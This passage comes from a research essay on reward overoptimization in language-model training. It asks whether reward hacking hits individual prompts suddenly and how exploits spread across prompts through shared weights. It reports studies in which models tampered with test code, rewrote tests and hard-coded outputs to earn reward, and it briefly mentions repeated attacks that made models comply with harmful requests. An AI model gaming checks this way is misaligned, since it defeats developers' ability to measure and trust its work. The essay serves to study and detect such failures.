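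On about 71% of all the problems, correct answers had the higher mean score but incorrect answers had the larger spread. If scores are normally distributed, accuracy on these problems will eventually decline as n grows. Overall accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192, which fits the earlier calculation that such declines can take 20 nats of log n, more than any experiment can cover.

Iyengar also compares individual problems, using eight language models to judge 100 answers to each of 500 maths problems. The experiment varies the number of judge calls per answer and accepts an answer by majority vote. On 61% of the problems, going from one call to nine lowered the highest success rate that more sampling could reach, but the mean of this ceiling stayed at about 0.72. The remaining problems must therefore have gained more on average than the 61% lost. A third of the wrong answers were accepted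 by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes made their acceptance more certain. Nine calls raised the ceiling on 86% of a set of harder science questions.

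## Reinforcement learning runs: when prompts fail together

Reinforcement learning changes weights that all prompts share, so training on one prompt can make an exploit more likely on another that training has not yet reached. This does not happen in best-of-n, where the answers drawn for one prompt have no effect on any other.

If prompts fail suddenly but at different times during the run, the average still changes smoothly. If the shared weights make many prompts fail at about the same time, the average drops sharply, and a developer measuring the gold reward will see the drop. A training curve therefore reveals sudden failures better when prompts tend to fail together.

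### How an exploit spreads between prompts

Many recent training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the mean for that prompt. It then makes answers above the mean more likely and answers below it less likely. Each update also changes the probability of similar answers to other prompts, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

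Suppose that a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and that a share V of the model's answers to every prompt earn the 1. The verifier also wrongly accepts one particular exploit on a share u of the prompts. On those prompts the exploit beats the mean by 1 − V, and on the others it falls short by V. If the model writes the exploit equally often on all prompts, and each prompt has the same influence on the rest, the net push is

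u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

An exploit that works on 30% of prompts therefore becomes more common while the model's answers pass 20% of the time, and less common once they pass 50%. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) derives this rule as an approximation and studies the effect in a network small enough that the probability of every possible answer could be computed.

Li, Pandey and Chen used 64 single-digit multiplication problems with 100 possible answers each. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer on every problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, which left the verifier's error rate unchanged. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted answers. After training, they made up 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 shared one. At a learning rate three times higher, the shared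 wrong answer's portion grew by 60 percentage points on average and rose in all ten runs, while wrong answers specific to one problem still became rarer.

They repeated the experiment with a separate copy of the network for each problem to check that the shared weights were responsible. The effect of sharing a wrong answer almost disappeared. Each doubling of the number of problems that shared it added 2.1 points with shared weights and 0.2 points with separate copies.

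This is good evidence that prompts can fail together because they share weights, although the network has only about 100,000 parameters and the experimenters planted the wrong answers during earlier training. Failure was also far from complete. At the lower learning rate, the wrong answer shared by all 64 problems became more likely than the right answer on only 16% of them, and between 2% and 56% of accepted answers were wrong at the end of the ten runs.

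Flips should therefore coincide most often when one exploit works on nearly every prompt, such as tampering with the code that checks the answers. Exploiting the generic rubric criteria that Yang and colleagues suspected would be another example. If an exploit works on only one prompt, training on the others doesn't reinforce it and may even suppress it.

The link between prompts comes from the training process, not the objective. At the exact optimum of KL-penalized training, the exponential tilting described earlier, the answers to each prompt depend only on that prompt's own rewards. In the multiplication experiment, a strong KL penalty brought the problem-specific wrong answers back to their original share. It also reduced accuracy from 98% to 82%, because the influence of other prompts had helped.

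### 1,495 problems followed through one run

The most detailed record of individual prompts during reinforcement learning is about improvement, not hacking. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems with GRPO. At each of 14 checkpoints, they sampled 32 answers to each of 1,495 training problems. The mean success rate rose from 65.5% to 79.8%.

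Li, Chen and Lu emphasize how much individual problems varied. For 55% of the problems, the highest and lowest success rates differed by at least 25 points. For 53%, the success rate reversed direction at least once by their main criterion, which ignores changes below 12.5 points.

Sampling noise could explain much of this. With 32 answers, the measured success rate of a problem whose true rate is 50% has a standard deviation of about 9 points. Over 14 checkpoints, its highest and lowest measurements would differ by about 30 points on average even if the model never changed. At a true rate of 80%, the average gap would be 24 points. A change of 12.5 points between checkpoints is about one standard error of the difference at a true rate of 50%. When Li, Chen and Lu ignored changes below 25 points, 5% of the problems reversed direction.

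The changes from start to finish were much more uniform. The mean change was a gain of 14.2 points and the mean absolute change was 15.8 points, so gains averaged 15.0 points per problem and losses 0.8 points. Because nearly all the movement was upward, the average curve showed the right direction for most problems.

The run's 7,473 steps match the number of problems in the training set, so each problem probably came up once. If so, most of the improvement on any given problem must have come from training on the others, and an exploit could spread the same way. We can't tell from the record whether individual problems improved suddenly, because the later checkpoints are between 500 and about 3,500 steps apart. A similar record with closer checkpoints, from a run in which the model learns to hack, would be close to the direct test missing from the literature.

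### A simulator that works prompt by prompt

The 325 coding runs in *SimHack* do involve hacking. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters under 33 recipes, which differed in prompt order, answers per prompt, learning rate and other settings. In most runs the model could tamper with the way its code was tested, and in the rest it could tailor its code to the visible examples. The researchers define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

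SimHack predicts the onset without training the model. For every prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It estimates the starting probabilities by sampling the untrained model, 1,024 times per prompt in the larger set of runs. At each simulated step, the recipe selects a batch of prompts, and the simulator draws outcomes for each from that prompt's current probabilities.

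The simulator then imitates a GRPO update. It subtracts the prompt's mean reward from each outcome's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all outcomes for a prompt earn the same reward, that prompt has no effect on the update.

The simulator uses two sets of fitted numbers to model how prompts affect each other. The "sender" numbers describe how reinforcing a correct answer or a hack on one prompt affects other prompts, and the "receiver" numbers describe how strongly each prompt responds. The simulator averages the sender numbers over the batch, weighted by the standardized rewards. It then compares this average with each prompt's receiver numbers and shifts that prompt's odds of solving and of hacking accordingly, even if the prompt was not in the batch. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of onset dates.

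Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset of hacking under eight recipes for the larger one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets across recipes was 0.85. The error was exactly zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because hacking never reached half of the answers, in which case Deng and colleagues set the onset to the final step. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%.

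Real runs were less predictive of each other. The median onset of five runs differed from the median of five other runs of the same recipe by 23.5% on average. The point at which hacking takes over therefore depends a good deal on chance, so each prompt is unlikely to have a fixed flip threshold measured in training steps.

All the published accuracy figures are for the hacking rate over many prompts. SimHack produces a trajectory for each prompt, but Deng and colleagues do not compare any of these with a real trajectory, so the figures are not evidence about how individual prompts fail.

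The logs due for release will also track individual prompts only coarsely. Most runs used 992 problems and 16 problems per step, so one pass through the problems takes 62 steps. The average run in this group lasted about 222 steps, so each problem came up three or four times, usually with 16 answers each time. An analyst could date the flip on a problem only to within about 62 steps. If hacking took over in fewer steps than that in some runs, many of the problems must have flipped without any training on them during the takeover.

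### Prompt order and the number of answers

Putting the easiest problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest that the hard problems then pile up late in the run, where correct answers are rare and compete only weakly with the hacks. The u − V rule is consistent with this explanation, since an exploit gains more when few other answers pass.

The 96.6% delay mentioned earlier comes from real training runs. It is the average difference between four hand-designed orders, chosen with the simulator, and four baseline orders. All eight used the same set of problems, so the delay came entirely from their order. Before hacking took over, the rate of correct answers without hacking was also 4.7% higher, in relative terms, with the hand-designed orders. A prompt's flip threshold in reinforcement learning therefore depends on what the model trained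 on beforehand.

Sampling more answers per prompt can make the failure start earlier, which fits the idea that the model must produce an exploit before training can reinforce it. If the model writes an exploit once in 1,000 answers, a batch of 16 prompts with 16 answers each has a 23% chance of containing it at least once. With 64 answers per prompt, the chance is 64%.

SimHack also ranks prompts by how strongly hacking on them encourages hacking on other prompts. The sample answers from the three highest-ranked prompts were crude shortcuts or hard-coded results. In the runs with visible examples, clear hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary mistakes that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually dominated. The ranking is a plausible guide to which prompts to remove, but it still needs testing, because Deng and colleagues do not report a run without the high-risk prompts.

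### Sharp turns in training curves

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found average curves that turned sharply. They trained two models, with about 4 and 3 billion parameters, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty, and gave them the ability to rewrite the tests that determined the reward. The runs went through three phases:

- **Steps 0 to 10:** The models often tried to rewrite the tests but usually failed, because their own code could not pass the checks they wrote.
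- **Steps 10 to 25:** The models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
- **After step 25:** The models went back to rewriting the tests, this time in a way that always passed, and successful hacking came to dominate.

The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. Each step used 16 problems, so the first 25 steps involved at most 400 problems. If the training set was about as large as SimHack's, most problems had not yet come up when the third phase began. In that case, the new form of hacking must have spread through the shared weights.

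Wu and Tang attribute the return to hacking to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. The larger model kept solving easier problems honestly and never entered the third phase, though the smaller one still did. Wu and Tang also capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. Successful hacking took over sooner when the cap was lower.

Their plots pool the answers to all problems, so the phases may not describe what happened on any single problem. The larger model's final hacking rate on held-out problems was 99.9%, so almost every prompt had failed, and at most 0.2% could have had a hacking rate below one half. The smaller model's rate was 78.9%, and we can't tell from that average how the hacking was spread over prompts.

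Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports flips on a single prompt. The company, which provides tools for training AI models, asked a 1-billion-parameter model for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded stories that contained a particular word. Each word had its own run of 100 steps.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
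|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Every word's share eventually rose sharply, but rarer words took longer. The delay grew more slowly with rarity than in the exact policy-gradient model, where the waiting time for a rare exploit is roughly proportional to 1/p. "Copper" was five times rarer than "midnight" but took only two and a half times as long. The starting shares of the rarest words are uncertain because they match counts of only 1, 2 and 3 stories out of 640.

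In related runs with more structured writing tasks, Prime Intellect found that the share of answers containing the hidden word stayed near zero, rose to about half within roughly 20 steps, and then saturated. The difference in rewards between answers, which drives the update, peaked within two steps of the hack taking off. The timing again depended on difficulty. When an answer had to meet every stated requirement to earn any visible reward, the share reached half at step 38. In the slowest condition, where the model earned partial credit on seven requirements, it took until step 77.

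Experiments in 2022 with simpler reinforcement learning agents varied the agents' network size, action precision, observation noise and training length. The more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. At some capability thresholds, the agents' behaviour changed qualitatively and the true reward fell sharply. These thresholds mostly separate one agent from another, so the experiments show that an average can change abruptly, but not how the failures were distributed over individual situations.

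### Hacking on tasks outside the training set

An exploit can also spread to prompts outside the training set. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the files that checked the solution. Only two of eight models learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The other six first learned from about 15,600 example solutions written by a stronger model, of which 1.2%, or fewer than 200, were hacks. Two of the six then began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and peaked at rates of 80% to 90%.

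Khalifa and colleagues then tested three models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where hacking meant writing code that fitted only the visible tests. After training on the puzzles, the share of passing solutions that an AI monitor judged to be hacks rose from 4% to 41% in one model and from 3% to 38% in another. Training had therefore changed the second model's behaviour on quite different prompts, but less than on the puzzles, more than 96% of which it hacked. A fall in honest successes would also raise the HumanEval rates, because they are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

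On the puzzles, one model hacked 60.0% of the time with random sampling and 60.7% of the time with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. If the model had a 60% chance of hacking on every puzzle, greedy decoding should have pushed the rate towards 100%. The near-equal rates are easier to explain if the model hacked some puzzles almost every time and others almost never.

Another model's hacking rate rose from 85.0% with sampling to 96.3% with greedy decoding, which suggests that it had an intermediate chance of hacking on many puzzles. Neither comparison is conclusive, because choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely answer. Khalifa and colleagues instead interpret the same figures as a sign that the second model's answers had collapsed into one stereotyped hack, while the first model's remained more varied.

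Models differ in how readily hacking spreads from one problem to another. The non-profit research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found that Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* suggests that these models tend not to carry hacking over to new problems. After fine-tuning on examples of 13 exploit types, a Qwen 3 model and one of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models could each find about 35% of the other 13 types when asked to. Without being asked, the GPT-OSS model used an exploit about 25% of the time and the Qwen model less than 5%.

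The design of the problems may have contributed to the slow learning. If the exploit types were spread evenly, each one worked on only about 4% of the problems. Under the u − V rule, training on other prompts does little to reinforce such an exploit and may make it less likely.

In a separate experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned a GPT-OSS model on examples of exploits and repeatedly tested it on types of exploit that were not in the examples. Because this was supervised training, it shows how the behavior spreads through shared weights but not how reinforcement learning discovers it. Across the held-out types, the exploit rate rose from 0.03% at step 1 to 6.6% at step 44, 35% at step 76 and 61% at step 228.

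Four of the types did not appear in the first three measurements, up to step 15. They reached 4.0% at step 44 and 33% at step 76, close to the overall rates. Because the main rise came at about the same time even for types first seen at different times, a late first sighting in a limited sample is weak evidence of a late flip.

### What a smooth training curve can rule out

A smooth curve against training steps rules out many prompts flipping in the same step. A prompt's hacking rate can rise by at most 100 points, so if the average never rises by more than 2 points per step, at most 2% of the prompts can flip completely in any one step, unless others recover at the same time. But every prompt could still flip suddenly within 50 steps, with 2% flipping in each step.

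A curve plotted against KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues plotted theirs, can be smooth even if many prompts fail at the same time. The usual formula for best-of-n gives every prompt the same divergence, but a training run's divergence is an average over prompts. An average of 1 nat may mean that every prompt moved by 1 nat, or that one prompt in seven switched entirely to an exploit while the others did not change. If the exploit's original probability was 1/1000, that switch takes 6.9 nats. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) makes the related point that models with the same divergence can behave very differently, and reports large differences in response length that the estimated divergence did not reflect.

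The table compares two extreme cases in which every prompt has an exploit with an original probability of 1/1000. In one, all prompts flip together, and in the other they flip one after another, each instantly.

| Average share of exploits | Average KL if all prompts flip together (nats) | Average KL if they flip one after another (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 2.76 | 3.45 |
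| 90% | 5.89 | 6.22 |

The two columns never differ by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the plotted curves would look nearly the same. As with a single prompt, a collapse that is sudden in training steps would look gradual when plotted against divergence. We therefore can't tell from the smooth reinforcement learning curves from Gao and colleagues whether the prompts failed together.

Researchers often smooth training curves further before publishing them. Khalifa and colleagues applied a rolling average, which turns an instant jump into a ramp as long as the averaging window. Averaging several runs has a similar effect if hacking takes over at a different step in each, as it did in SimHack. Sharp turns are easiest to find in the raw curve of a single run.

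Even a raw curve can miss a small group of prompts that fail badly. If 3% of the prompts have flipped completely and each step samples 16 prompts at random, about 61% of the steps will include none of them. The measured hacking rate will be zero at those steps and at least 6% at the others. This pattern is hard to distinguish from noise without a record of which prompts failed.

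## Other smooth curves that were taken apart

Published records of overoptimization are not detailed enough to tell whether individual prompts fail suddenly. Researchers have examined the individual curves behind several other smooth averages, such as a language model's loss during training and the learning curves of people and animals. Some had steps, and others were as smooth as the average.

### Token losses in pretraining

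In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, as training steps, data or model size increase. Wang, Yang and colleagues followed the losses of individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. They wanted to separate three explanations for the power law:

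- It comes from the training process as a whole, such as the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or random noise.
- The loss on every single token falls as a power law.
- The model learns different tokens at different times, and the power law reflects how those times are spread out.

To choose between the explanations, they compared the same tokens across three training runs with different random seeds. In the examples they show, the loss on a token stays flat, drops within a fairly short stretch of training and then levels off. The drop comes at about the same point in all three runs, so noise probably doesn't determine its timing. The individual curves also don't look like power laws, which leaves the third explanation.

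The three runs in this check presumably shared a learning-rate schedule, so their agreement doesn't rule out an effect of the schedule. The published examples may also be unusually clear. A larger set of 50 tokens covers all stages of training, but Wang and colleagues picked tokens with a strong signal, which are more likely to show visible drops.

They then fitted the loss on each token with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between two plateaus. Its four free parameters are the loss before the drop, the loss after it, the time τ at the centre of the drop and the sharpness λ. The drop goes from 10% to 90% complete over an interval of 4.4/λ. The fitted learning times τ followed an approximate power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later.

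Finally, they replaced every token's drop with one average drop, shifted to that token's learning time. The slope of the total loss then depends only on the shape of the average drop and on how many tokens have their learning time near each point, much as the average gold reward depended on the distribution of flip thresholds in the mixtures described earlier. The reconstructed slope closely matched the real one, whether plotted against training steps, data or model size. In four more tests on a 19-million-parameter model, with different training data and tokenizers, R² was between 0.955 and 0.988.

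### Does fitting a sigmoid presuppose a step?

A sigmoid has exactly one drop, so the fit gives a learning time even for a token that never had a step. A sigmoid can also fit a straight line almost perfectly, with a very small λ and both plateaus outside the observed range. A good fit is therefore not evidence of a step unless the drops are also narrow compared with the spread of learning times.

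The match with the total loss is weak evidence too. Each token's fit has four free numbers, so the fitted curves will usually add up to something close to the real average. Wang and colleagues also report that the average drop had nearly the same shape in seven kinds of text, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999, where 1 means identical. But if they computed the drops from the fitted sigmoids, as their formulas suggest, the slope of every drop is a bell curve by construction. Two bell curves have a cosine similarity of about 0.995 even when their widths differ by 15%.

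The learning times are more informative. If every token followed the same gradual power law, the fits would put nearly all the learning times in one place, and the reconstruction would miss the long tail of the average. Noise could scatter the learning times, because a sigmoid may fit a chance drop in a noisy curve. But a chance drop would come at a different time in another run, so the comparison across seeds matters more than the quality of the fits. That comparison would be stronger if it covered all the tokens. The public data include the loss curves of a million tokens, so someone could test whether sigmoids predict held-out checkpoints better than gradual curves do.

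The steps are clearest in an artificial task, where they are visible in the raw curves. A small model learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, and its loss was computed only on the answer, one of 23 tokens. On most examples, the loss began near the level of guessing, fell fairly sharply and ended near zero. When all ten lengths were equally common, the average loss fell almost linearly instead of as a power law. This supports the third explanation, that the shape of the average depends on the mix of easy and hard material.

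The order of learning was fairly stable. Wang and colleagues trained two models on different mixes of lengths and found a correlation of 0.87 between the orders in which they learned the 5,955 test examples that both learned during the observed period. The timing was easier to change. Raising the share of the training mix given to examples the model was about to learn by 10 percentage points let it reach a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. The loss on individual examples dropped earlier but no more steeply.

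Reward exploits might respond in the same way. In the SimHack experiments, changing the order of the training prompts delayed the onset of hacking, though nobody measured whether individual flips became less sharp. On the arithmetic task, how sharp a drop was had no strong relation to when it happened. Similarly, in the exact policy gradient model, rarer exploits took longer to appear but no longer to take over.

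Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to speed up training on real text. Favouring samples with many tokens due to be learned soon made the validation loss fall 11% faster. Fitting a power law to each whole sample's loss and favouring the samples with the most predicted improvement gained about 12%. The speedup therefore doesn't depend on steps in the loss. A sample's smooth curve is already an average over its many tokens.

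### Repeated attempts at the same problem

When a model gets k attempts at each problem and succeeds if any attempt is correct, its average failure rate over many problems also follows a power law in k. On a single problem where each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than the average. Schaeffer and colleagues traced the difference to the spread of p across problems.

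In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then the integral of (1 − p)^k over p from 0 to 1. Substituting q = 1 − p turns this into the integral of q^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). The last column of the table gives 1/(k + 2), the average success probability of the problems that are still unsolved.

| Attempts, k | Failure rate on one problem with p = 1/2 | Average failure rate, p spread evenly | Average p among unsolved problems |
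|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 100 | less than 10⁻³⁰ | 0.99% | 0.98% |

As the number of attempts grows, the problems still unsolved are increasingly hard, so the average improves more and more slowly, even though each attempt at a given problem has the same chance of success.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the density of success probabilities p across problems is approximately C·p^(b − 1) near p = 0, for positive constants b and C. Then for large k, the negative logarithm of the average success rate is approximately C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, and is nearly equal to the average failure rate. The exponent depends only on the hardest problems, those with p near 0. The evenly spread case has b = 1 and C = 1, which gives 1/k. Conversely, under mild conditions, an average that follows a power law with exponent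 b implies a density of this form near zero.

They checked this on published data in which seven small models made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 maths problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as expected, while the averages across problems followed power laws with exponents between 0.19 and 0.37. By the formula fitted to the largest model, reducing the average failure rate from 50% to 20% takes about 21 times as many attempts, from about 120 to about 2,600. On any single problem, the same improvement takes only 2.3 times as many.

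The same pattern appeared in attempts to make models comply with 159 harmful requests, except with a version of Llama 3. That model complied with every request within the limit of 10,000 attempts, and the attacks' average failure rate fell faster than a power law because no requests were hard enough to create a slow tail. The maths results can't follow a power law forever either, because there are only 128 problems. The average failure rate must eventually fall exponentially, at a rate set by the hardest problem the model can solve.

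The individual curves here are smooth, and the average hides how much the problems vary in difficulty. A step appears only in a single series of attempts, where each problem is solved at a particular attempt. The same formula applies to an exploit under best-of-n, so a similar spread of exploit probabilities across prompts would stretch the average decline well beyond the three nats of log n that a single prompt takes.

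### Hidden changes within a single example

The curve for a single example can also be a kind of average. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that a model may need several skills to predict one token, and that its loss on that token combines their effects. They split each change in an example's loss into contributions from movement along particular directions in the model's weight space, then grouped examples whose contributions changed at similar times.

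They tested this on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a 1. In the best group, only 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% when they grouped the examples by the separate contributions. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, which forms a set of groups for every direction and so has more chances to produce a good one.

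The result is also weaker evidence of suddenness than the title suggests. Kangaslahti and colleagues place a breakthrough where a curve accelerates most, but even a smooth curve has such a point. They also discarded examples whose loss contribution rises along a direction, which removed nearly half the tokens on average in the addition task. Both models had only three layers.

Whether overoptimization looks gradual or sudden can depend on the unit being measured. The gold reward for one response combines qualities such as accuracy and tone. If these fail at different optimization strengths, the gold reward on a single prompt could fall gradually even though each quality collapses suddenly. For a developer, the whole response is usually the right unit, because that is what a user sees.

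### The debate over learning curves

Psychologists have argued about averages since at least the 1930s, when Krechevsky insisted on studying each animal individually. The tests in the early 1960s that followed Estes's warning about mean curves included more than Bower's experiment on letter pairs.

One method was the backward learning curve, which lines up all learners at the point where they solve the task and averages their earlier answers. Accuracy before that point should stay at chance if people guess until they suddenly find the answer, as the all-or-none model assumes, and rise if they learn gradually. *Component learning* reports that in several studies where people sorted items into two categories, accuracy was flat at 50% until the solution. The seven experiments in *A fundamental property of all or none models*, with children, adults and rats, gave the all-or-none model substantial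 support, but some learning curves drawn from the answers before the last error departed significantly from a flat line.

This method would suit reinforcement learning. A researcher could align each prompt's checkpoints at its last good response and measure how often exploits appeared before it. Exploits should be about equally rare at all earlier checkpoints if the flip was sudden, but become more common toward the last good response if the decline was gradual. The test could work with a single response per prompt at each checkpoint if there are many checkpoints. However, it assumes that good responses stop completely after the flip. If 5% of responses stay good, the last good one may come long after the flip, and a sudden change will look gradual.

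Studies of individual animals have also found gradual learning. Harris fitted curves to the trial-by-trial responses of individual rats, following a suggestion by Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004). Responding often began after a delay and then increased relatively gradually. A model in which learning grows smoothly from the start but produces responses only after passing a threshold fitted each rat as well as the original curve. A late start therefore doesn't prove that anything sudden happened inside the animal. In the exact policy gradient model, the parameter also changes continuously throughout the long plateau before an exploit takes over.

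Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, conclude that learning is both. They describe mice that learned to lick for water after one tone and to hold back after another. With rewards available, performance improved slowly, but in occasional trials without a reward the mice told the tones apart much earlier. They had learned the difference quickly but were slow to act on it when rewards were available. Something similar may happen with exploits, since the Qwen model that EleutherAI fine-tuned could find many exploits when asked but rarely used them otherwise. A test that only counts exploits in ordinary responses could place the change later than it happened.

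To make sudden changes visible in a group, Moore and Kuchibhotla recommend lining up animals at the point where each one's performance reaches a set criterion. This can create a false jump from noise, just as lining up prompts at their largest drops can. An animal that guesses throughout, scored in blocks of 20 trials, has a 70% chance of reaching 70% correct at least once in 20 blocks. Its scores would then fall back, whereas an animal that had learned would keep its gains, so the scores to examine are those after the criterion is reached.

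Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, compared the risks of fitting models to individuals with those of fitting them to averages. Individual data contain more noise, so a curve fitted to one learner may describe chance variation.

Toxicologists have long explained smooth dose-response curves by assuming that each animal has its own tolerance, a dose above which it dies. But the same curve would appear if all animals were equally vulnerable and died by chance at each dose, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart because each animal can die only once.

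### Limits of the analogy

Sudden changes are sometimes visible in an average curve. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and found that its average loss dropped steeply at around 20,000 to 30,000 training steps with every random seed. The drop began when parts of the model abruptly specialised in grammatical relations between words, and the model's accuracy on grammar tests jumped soon afterwards. When Chen and colleagues suppressed this specialisation, the grammatical abilities did not emerge.

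Many words apparently depended on the same internal change, so the model improved on them together, as prompts that share an exploit can fail together. We can't infer from the smooth token-loss average whether an overoptimization curve hides sudden failures on individual prompts, because the shape of an average depends on how closely the individual changes coincide.

Token losses are also much easier to measure than rewards. A model assigns an exact probability to a fixed token, so one reading per checkpoint is enough. A prompt's gold reward is an average over possible responses, which an experimenter can only estimate by sampling. The experimenter could instead take the exploit that a model wrote at the end of training and compute the probability of the same text at every earlier checkpoint. This would work best for short, stereotyped exploits. A long exploit can appear in many wordings,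 and the probability of any one of them may be a poor guide to the exploit's total probability.

Most learning curves move in one direction, while responses to an overoptimized prompt first get better and then worse. The improvement could be gradual and the failure sudden on the same prompt, so evidence about how models learn may not apply to how they start to exploit a reward. The failure also depends on how the proxy ranks the responses, which has no equivalent in pretraining.

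The published cases may not be typical either. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws attract attention because they are interesting, and that benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a smooth average when they have found something surprising beneath it. These cases show that averaging can hide both steps and differences in speed, and they offer ways to look for both, but they are not evidence that reward exploits take over suddenly on individual prompts.

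## What an average can say about the worst cases

Suppose a developer optimizes a model against a proxy and measures the reward gap on each of 1,000 prompts. An average curve gives only the mean of these gaps. Quantiles describe individual prompts better. For example, 99% of prompts have gaps no larger than the 99th percentile. The mean of the worst 1%, which financial risk managers call expected shortfall, is the average over the ten prompts with the largest gaps.

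The reward gap measures how far the proxy overstates quality, and it can grow without any harm to the user. If both rewards start at 0 and the proxy reward rises by 3 while the gold reward rises by 1, the gap is 2, but the user gets a better answer. To measure harm, the developer can apply the same statistics to each prompt's loss, which is the gold reward before optimization minus the gold reward after it.

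### One mean loss, two distributions

A mean loss of 0.05 over 1,000 prompts can come from a loss of 0.05 on every prompt, or from a loss of 5 on ten prompts and nothing on the rest.

| Statistic | 0.05 on every prompt | 5 on ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 0.05 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 0.05 | 5 |

Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts each lose 5 on a gold scale where ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 1. Those losses are disasters, but if the other 990 prompts lose nothing, the mean loss is 0.05, which nobody would notice. The 99th percentile loss is zero because 99% of the prompts lose nothing. The mean loss over the worst 1% is 5, but measuring it reliably takes a large test. If 1% of all prompts lose 5, a test of 128 prompts has a 28% chance of including none of them, and its measured mean loss would then be zero.

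Real losses can be this concentrated. Gui and colleagues studied 65 pairings of a task with a learned reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt. They used half of each pairing's data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. The limits raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over all 65 pairings, but by 9.2 points on six of them, all from the same set of programming problems. Those six account for the whole average gain, so the other 59 added nothing on balance. Each pairing is itself an average over prompts, so losses on individual prompts may be even more concentrated.

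Models with the same average can also differ in how badly they fail. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) compared the severity of errors in open-weight language models and found 85 pairs with matching accuracy but clearly different severity distributions. Over most of the range, error frequency fell more steeply with severity in larger models than in smaller ones, but it fell less steeply among the most severe errors.

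### When a small mean loss is reassuring

If no prompt has a negative loss, the mean limits how many prompts can have a large loss. By Markov's inequality, the share of prompts with a loss of at least L is at most the mean loss divided by L, because those prompts contribute at least that share times L to the mean. With a mean loss of 0.05, at most 5% of prompts can have a loss of 1 or more, and at most 1% can have a loss of 5 or more. The concentrated case in the table reaches this limit. The bound needs no other assumption about the distribution of losses.

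The bound can fail if the developer knows only the net mean, because gains on some prompts offset losses on others. Suppose 100 prompts lose 5 each and 900 gain 0.5 each. The net mean loss is still 0.05, but 10% of prompts have lost 5, ten times the share the inequality would seem to allow. If 50 prompts lose 5 and 950 gain 0.5, the average improves by 0.225 while one user in twenty gets a terrible answer. The average is therefore least informative near its peak, where many prompts have gained. In the straight-ramp model that reproduced the best-of-n formula, half of the prompts had already collapsed when the average peaked.

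A limit on the gains partly restores the bound. If no prompt can gain more than G, adding G to all the losses makes them non-negative, so the share of prompts losing at least L is at most (mean loss + G)/(L + G). With a mean loss of 0.05, L = 5 and G = 0.5, this is 0.55/5.5, or 10%, which matches the example.

Reporting losses separately, with each gain counted as zero, is better because it gives a tighter limit on how many prompts can have become much worse. In the run that Li, Chen and Lu followed on 1,495 maths problems, the average success rate rose by a net 14.2 points, and losses averaged 0.8 points per problem. Given that average loss, at most 3.2% of the problems, or about 48, can have lost 25 points or more. Given only the net change, with gains of up to 100 points possible, the limit is 69%.

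### When a test finds no failures

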